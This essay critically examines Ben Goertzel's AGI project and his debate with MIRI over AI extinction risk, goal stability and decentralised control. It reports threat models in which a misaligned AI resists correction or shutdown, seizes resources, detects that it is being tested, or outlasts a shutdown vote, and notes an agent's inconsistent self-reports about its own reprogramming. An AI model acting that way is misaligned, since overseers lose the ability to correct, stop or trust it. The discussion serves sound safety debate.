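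The objection was good, but an ordinary language model wrote the agent's side of the dialogue, and the same model might have objected in the same way if given a transcript of the earlier session. Goertzel doesn't report comparing the two. The numbers also seem inconsistent. In the first account, the colleague exposed five of the agent's seven beliefs about itself as inflated. The agent later wrote that the colleague had caught two of seven and used that figure to estimate a quantity in the theorem, which Goertzel took as a sign of grounding. According to the post's subtitle, the agent reprogrammed itself as a result, but a few days later the agent wrote that the new audit code was not running in its main loop.

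Goertzel says the agent, OmegaClaw, is not human-level AGI and has only a thin layer of Hyperon on top of standard language models. That makes it weak evidence for his main claim. By his 2023 definition, it may be a language-model system with a better memory.

Goertzel accepts that a story like this isn't enough, and he lists "one impressive demonstration" among the things that would not count as real progress. He says his team found that it had no set of tests for general intelligence. It now plans to build one, with mazes, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory, and to add one mechanism at a time, comparing each new version with the last. He says a good part should help on some measures straight away, even if the big jump comes later. This is his reply to the objection that intelligence might appear only once all the parts were in place, so that 19 out of 20 would show nothing.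 His concession is useful because it means Hyperon's parts can fail a test before the whole is finished. An obvious first test would be to give OmegaClaw and a plain OpenClaw agent the same language model and the same work for three months, and count the mistakes that each one repeats.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made the best-known case against projects like Hyperon in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go and speech recognition kept building their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but those programs were then overtaken by general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning. At first glance, Sutton's warning applies to Hyperon, which has hand-designed rules of logic and several kinds of memory modelled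 on the human mind.

Goertzel told Shapira that the lesson has a weak and a strong version. The weak one is that AI needs a lot of computing power, which he says most people in the field already knew. The strong one is that scale is all AI needs, which he thinks is false. He pointed to the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has 600,000 lines of software around the language model. He added that Sutton's own learning systems still forget old skills, even at a larger scale.

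However, Sutton argued only that researchers should back methods that keep improving with more computation, not that any method becomes clever if it is big enough. On that reading, the 600,000 lines may be the sort of human engineering that better models will make unnecessary.

Goertzel gave the Future of Life Institute a more persuasive answer, that the other old ideas in AI were never tried at sufficient scale. Researchers in logic-based AI spent their time choosing the best 500 facts to type in because their computers couldn't reason over a trillion. His own evolutionary programs used populations of a couple of thousand when the theory required far more. Language models can now turn ordinary sentences into logic, so nobody has to type in the facts. In his view, neural networks trained by backpropagation were the first of the old ideas to be scaled up. This argument is compatible in principle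 with Sutton's, since evolutionary search is a general method that can use more computation.

The difficulty is practical, because today's hardware favours neural networks, which mostly multiply matrices, while the Atomspace depends on searching graphs. Goertzel says that an approach like his has to rebuild the technology down to the chip, and meanwhile language models get most of the money and hardware. The figures so far measure how much the Atomspace can hold, but to answer Sutton, Goertzel would need to show that Hyperon gets steadily better at hard problems as it gets more computing power, as language models did before companies spent billions on them.

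## His reply to AI doom arguments, and who should control AGI

Goertzel has been arguing about AI doom since 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind to persuade the staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about making it safe. During the visit, Yudkowsky also showed Goertzel a programming language he was designing to build AGI himself. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later helped fund OpenCog, and Goertzel was the institute's director of research for a time. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel replied about two weeks later.

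### The argument that everyone dies

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. To finish a long project in the real world, an AI has to keep pursuing an outcome when things go wrong, much as the chess program Stockfish changes its plans but keeps trying to win. Developers don't write such an AI's goals but train a network until it behaves well, so its goals may only overlap with the ones they intended. Evolution similarly selected people for leaving descendants, but produced people who love sugar and invented junk food.

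Almost any goal is harder to reach if someone switches the AI off or gives it a different goal, and easier with more energy and materials. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore resist correction and take what people need to live. Developers usually learn from their mistakes and try again, but nobody could after this one. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't step in soon.

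Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim only about AI built with anything like present methods, and they think people could in principle build it safely one day. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel overlooks this condition when he accuses them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. The condition could have helped his argument, since he wants to design Hyperon's goals rather than leave them to training. But his OmegaClaw agent still depends on an ordinary language model, so for now MIRI's objection applies to his work too.

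Goertzel agrees that AI could kill everyone. He told Shapira that this wouldn't take a superintelligence, because buggy code connected to the American military's weapons might be enough. When Shapira asked how likely doom was, he answered "π percent", his way of saying that nobody can estimate it. He objects to the step from "possible" to "almost certain". In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), he wrote that he had never seen a clear argument for that step and had to construct one himself.

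One premise of the argument Goertzel constructed was that AI would probably improve too fast for people to stop it. In 2010 he thought this was possible but had no idea how likely it was. He now expects AGI to go from human level to well above it within a year, so he has moved closer to Yudkowsky on this point.

### Whether a clever AI could want something terrible

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it in *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, with an example about tiny titanium cubes. A clever person who needed the money could work out how to make enormous numbers of them. Another mind could do the same calculations and make the cubes for no further reason. It might understand ethics better than any philosopher and still make them, because that knowledge would play no part in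 choosing its actions.

Goertzel called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but his disagreement was narrower than that. Shapira separated three claims: that a hostile superintelligence is possible, that such minds are common among all possible minds, and that people are likely to build one. Goertzel thought the first was probably true and was unsure about the second. He said only the third matters, because nobody will pick a mind at random. He said a random child wouldn't love him, but he had raised his own children in a specific way.

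That is a good reply to arguments from random minds, but MIRI's current argument is about training. Evolution didn't pick humans at random either, yet they ended up wanting things it hadn't selected them to want. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the orthogonality thesis doesn't settle which goals are easy to put into an AI. So both sides accept that the third claim is the important one, and they disagree about how well developers can control what an AI comes to want.

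Goertzel's evidence that intelligence and kindness go together comes mostly from animals. He says mammals are smarter and kinder than reptiles, and that people extend compassion further than other mammals do. But mammals inherited parental care from shared ancestors, so the thousands of mammal species aren't independent tests of the link. Octopuses, which evolved their intelligence separately, mostly live alone and sometimes eat each other.

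He also points out that developers can change how language models behave through training, which suggests that AI can learn values. This is some evidence against MIRI's pessimism but not against orthogonality, because different training could presumably make an equally clever model crueller.

An AI that learned most of our values might still be unsafe. In 2010 Goertzel doubted that human values are fragile, since they have changed throughout history and take many forms. But a Viking and a Quaker both enjoyed food, company and the sight of their children, and an AI need not share any of those pleasures. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss AIs whose values are close to ours in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. Such an AI might want to preserve humanity but change people to suit its preferences, just as even keen conservationists might remove the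 mosquitoes that kill children.

How much a near miss matters depends on whether a superintelligence would push its goals to extremes. Goertzel thinks it wouldn't, and this is his deepest disagreement with Yudkowsky. He borrows the idea of "open-ended intelligence" from the researcher David Weinbaum, who describes a mind as a self-organising system with drives to keep itself going and to grow into something new. Goertzel expects such a mind to find achieving goals and gathering resources rather childish. He compares it to himself at the playground, where he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every game but doesn't much want to.

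But the children are safe because he is fond of them, not because he has lost interest in winning. A road builder can kill many hedgehogs by paving over them without any interest in defeating them. Goertzel also told Shapira that nobody can know what a society of superintelligences would be like. If so, he can't be confident that they wouldn't have a use for the matter and energy people live on.

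### Whether good goals would last

MIRI expects a superintelligence to protect its goals, which would be reassuring if the goals were good. But an AI's goals could change while it is becoming a superintelligence, perhaps by rewriting itself many times. Goertzel spent much of 2025 on the mathematics of this problem. He says he found a fairly rigorous argument that an AI would probably stay compassionate if it is already compassionate, is suitably designed and has plenty of computing power.

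He called it a fixed-point argument. A toy version, which is not his proof, shows the general idea. Let v stand for an AI's values and F(v) for the values of the successor it builds. A value system v* is a fixed point if F(v*) = v*, so an AI with those values passes them on unchanged. Suppose that within some region around v*, each rewrite halves the remaining distance to v*. After ten rewrites, an AI that starts in this region will be less than a thousandth of its original distance from v*. Goertzel wants to build the first AGI well inside such a region, centred on compassionate values.

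In the toy version, v* doesn't have to be kind, and a cruel value system could be just as stable. Goertzel says he has tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty superintelligence would probably become compassionate. So a great deal depends on the values the first AGI starts with.

He also has no such argument for an AI that is barely at human level. A superintelligence might simulate the consequences of changing its own code first, while a weaker AI would have to guess. If each guess had a 1 percent chance of permanently moving the AI out of the safe region, the chance of this happening within 40 rewrites would be about one in three.

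A weaker AI could still reason about each change beforehand and try it on a copy. Goertzel told Shapira that a proof would need a formal model of the human world, which nobody has, and that the world isn't even paying to put all known mathematics into formal logic. In 2010 he doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might allow such a proof, but it would have needed far too much computing power to be built.

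### Raising an AI like a child

Goertzel doesn't think developers can solve the problem by writing better rules, and he agrees with Yudkowsky that human values are too complex to list. He told the Future of Life Institute about *The Humanoids*, a Jack Williamson novel in which robots ordered to guard people from harm take away everyone's hammers and drug anyone who is unhappy. Adding more rules wouldn't help for long, because new cases keep arising that nobody listed.

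He would instead bring up an AGI as he brought up his children, by doing worthwhile things together and adding explicit principles later. He would let its values develop, since he expects an AI to get around any goal its makers try to fix forever, much as people got around evolution with birth control. But one of its top goals would be to change its goals slowly, and in close contact with people as their own values change. He admits that this offers no guarantee.

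Goertzel said that the three of his five children who have grown up are "pretty nice people". Shapira objected that it is hard to know how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel accepted that the capacity for compassion is innate. He said developers would have to build an equivalent capacity into an AI, then bring it out by working with the AI on things that help people.

That concession greatly weakens the analogy. Babies are born wanting company and caring what their parents think of them, so parents don't have to create these traits. A crocodile raised from the egg by a loving family would at most get used to people. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that even the habit of picking up values from one's surroundings may be a human quirk left over from life in tribes. If they are right, engineers would have to build into an AI the inborn traits that make parenting work on children, and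 nobody has shown how to do that.

Goertzel says this is no harder than other major engineering projects, such as building a bridge. But engineers learned to build bridges partly from the ones that collapsed. Parents have about fifteen years in which they are stronger than the child and can correct their mistakes, while Goertzel's timetable for AGI leaves developers about one year.

AI developers do have some advantages over parents. A model trained on human writing starts with detailed information about what people care about, and developers can raise a thousand copies in different ways, compare them and go back to an earlier version. This could teach them a lot about which upbringings work. Such comparisons are weaker evidence of how an AI would behave with real power, because a clever AI may detect that it is being tested. MIRI likens these tests to giving someone power in a board game,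 while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse real power.

### The cost of waiting

Goertzel is right that delaying AGI could lead to an enormous number of deaths. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. If AGI ended death on the day it arrived, each year of delay would mean that many more deaths, while extinction would kill all eight billion people. Even counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

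If Goertzel's π percent were a serious estimate, the extra year would have to remove about a quarter of the risk. If the risk were MIRI's 90 percent, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough. Both fractions would be smaller if AGI took some years to cure everything, or if people not yet born count. Extinction would be permanent, while a delayed AGI could still cure disease for everyone alive when it arrived.

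Goertzel stresses the dangers of waiting more than he did in 2010. He told Shapira that a world without AGI would still have nuclear weapons, ever better bioweapons and warlike leaders. If those risks are large enough, building a fairly safe AGI quickly would be the better choice. But he wouldn't estimate the risks numerically and said that a number wouldn't change what he does. His case for speed depends on AGI removing more danger than it adds, so it needs some comparison of the two.

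A delay would also have to be enforceable and used well. Goertzel thinks halting development is next to impossible, and that trying would drive it underground or hand it to a small elite. This is a better argument than the one about lives lost, because a pause that only careful developers observed could make things worse. But it isn't his only reason for opposing a delay, since he would speed up AI research even if he could slow everyone equally.

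In 2010 he had a more cautious plan. Researchers would build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superintelligence, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. The plan was sensible but assumed there would be time to study the results and some way for humanity to decide. His current timetable leaves little time for study, and he told Shapira that a benevolent world government is a pleasant idea for science fiction.

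### The interval he fears most

Goertzel is less worried about superintelligence than about the period just before it. AGI would then be powerful enough to help win a war or hold down a population, but still weak enough for people to make it do so. He fears an arms race in which an American AI and a Chinese AI each have to upgrade themselves faster than the other, leaving neither side time for caution. Meanwhile, he thinks job losses in poorer countries could lead to terrorism and fascist crackdowns. He also has no argument that an AI's goals would stay the same during this period.

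His remedy is decentralised AGI, which would run on many machines around the world with no single owner or controller. He told Shapira the choice was between a world where many groups in every country have AGI and one where Trump, Xi and Putin each control a large one. He argues that an AGI is less likely to take on one group's narrow aims when thousands or millions of people help to build and govern it. He also expects open development to be safer, as open-source software often is, because outsiders can find the faults.

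Decentralisation would help most against a dictator or company that wanted AGI for itself, which is a real danger. It would help much less if an AGI had goals that nobody intended. If a million people ran copies of the same AGI, a flaw in its training would be in every copy. Outsiders might find the flaw, but they would then have to persuade everyone to install the fix, including anyone who preferred the AGI as it was. Decentralisation also wouldn't necessarily stop the race, since many groups can race just as three can, and Goertzel's own group is one of them.

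Goertzel expects that once superintelligence arrives, the separate AIs will join into a "mindplex", something between a society and a single mind. Yudkowsky coined the word for Goertzel. The AIs could exchange parts of their minds directly instead of sending messages. Goertzel says there is a strong mathematical argument that they would cooperate, because agents that share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents that hide things from each other.

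Cooperation may well be more efficient for the AIs, but that doesn't make it good for people. Fishing boats that share sonar readings catch more than boats that don't, which is worse for the fish. For people to benefit, the AIs would have to care about them or need something from them, and a superintelligence might soon need nothing that people could offer. Goertzel conceded to Shapira that a mindplex could be malevolent. He expects a good one only if its members care about people from the start, so the outcome still depends on how developers build and raise them.

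### Rules based on computing power

Goertzel worries that fear of AI will lead to rules that the biggest companies write for their own benefit. The references for the Machine Learning Street Talk interview's chapters on regulation include Gary Marcus's book *Taming Silicon Valley*, a package of California bills and a paper by the AI researcher Sara Hooker on compute thresholds. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla announced the two bills, SB 892 and SB 893, in *Senator Padilla Introduces Artificial Intelligence Package*. One would have set safety standards for firms selling AI services to the state, and the other would have created a public centre for AI research.

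A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, because the link between computation and danger is uncertain and changes quickly. The best-known example at the time was another California bill, SB 1047, which isn't among the episode's references. It would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut down any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, two days before the episode came out. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards by a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

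A threshold is easy to check before training starts, and it doesn't burden universities and small companies. But it is poorly suited to the kind of AGI that Goertzel wants. Suppose 50 groups each train a specialist model with 2 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $10 million per model, and connect the models through a shared memory. Together they have used 10^27 operations, ten times the limit in SB 1047, but each model has used only a fifth of the limit. A regulator could add up the operations, but would first have to decide which models count as one system. Better software would weaken the rule further. If training became 100 times as efficient, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^24.

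California now requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though industry lobbying weakened the law, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether AI systems comply with state law. Congress has passed no equivalent, and in September 2026 OpenAI was still urging it to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

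A rule based on capability would suit a network of small models better, because a test of what the whole network can do doesn't depend on how anyone trained its parts. But someone would still have to submit the network for testing and switch it off if it failed. Goertzel wants an AGI with no central controller so that no president or company can seize it, but that would also mean nobody could be sure of stopping it. The network's members could agree in advance that a majority vote would shut it down, but many would be earning money from it, and they would have to notice the danger and finish voting before the AGI found a way to carry on without them.
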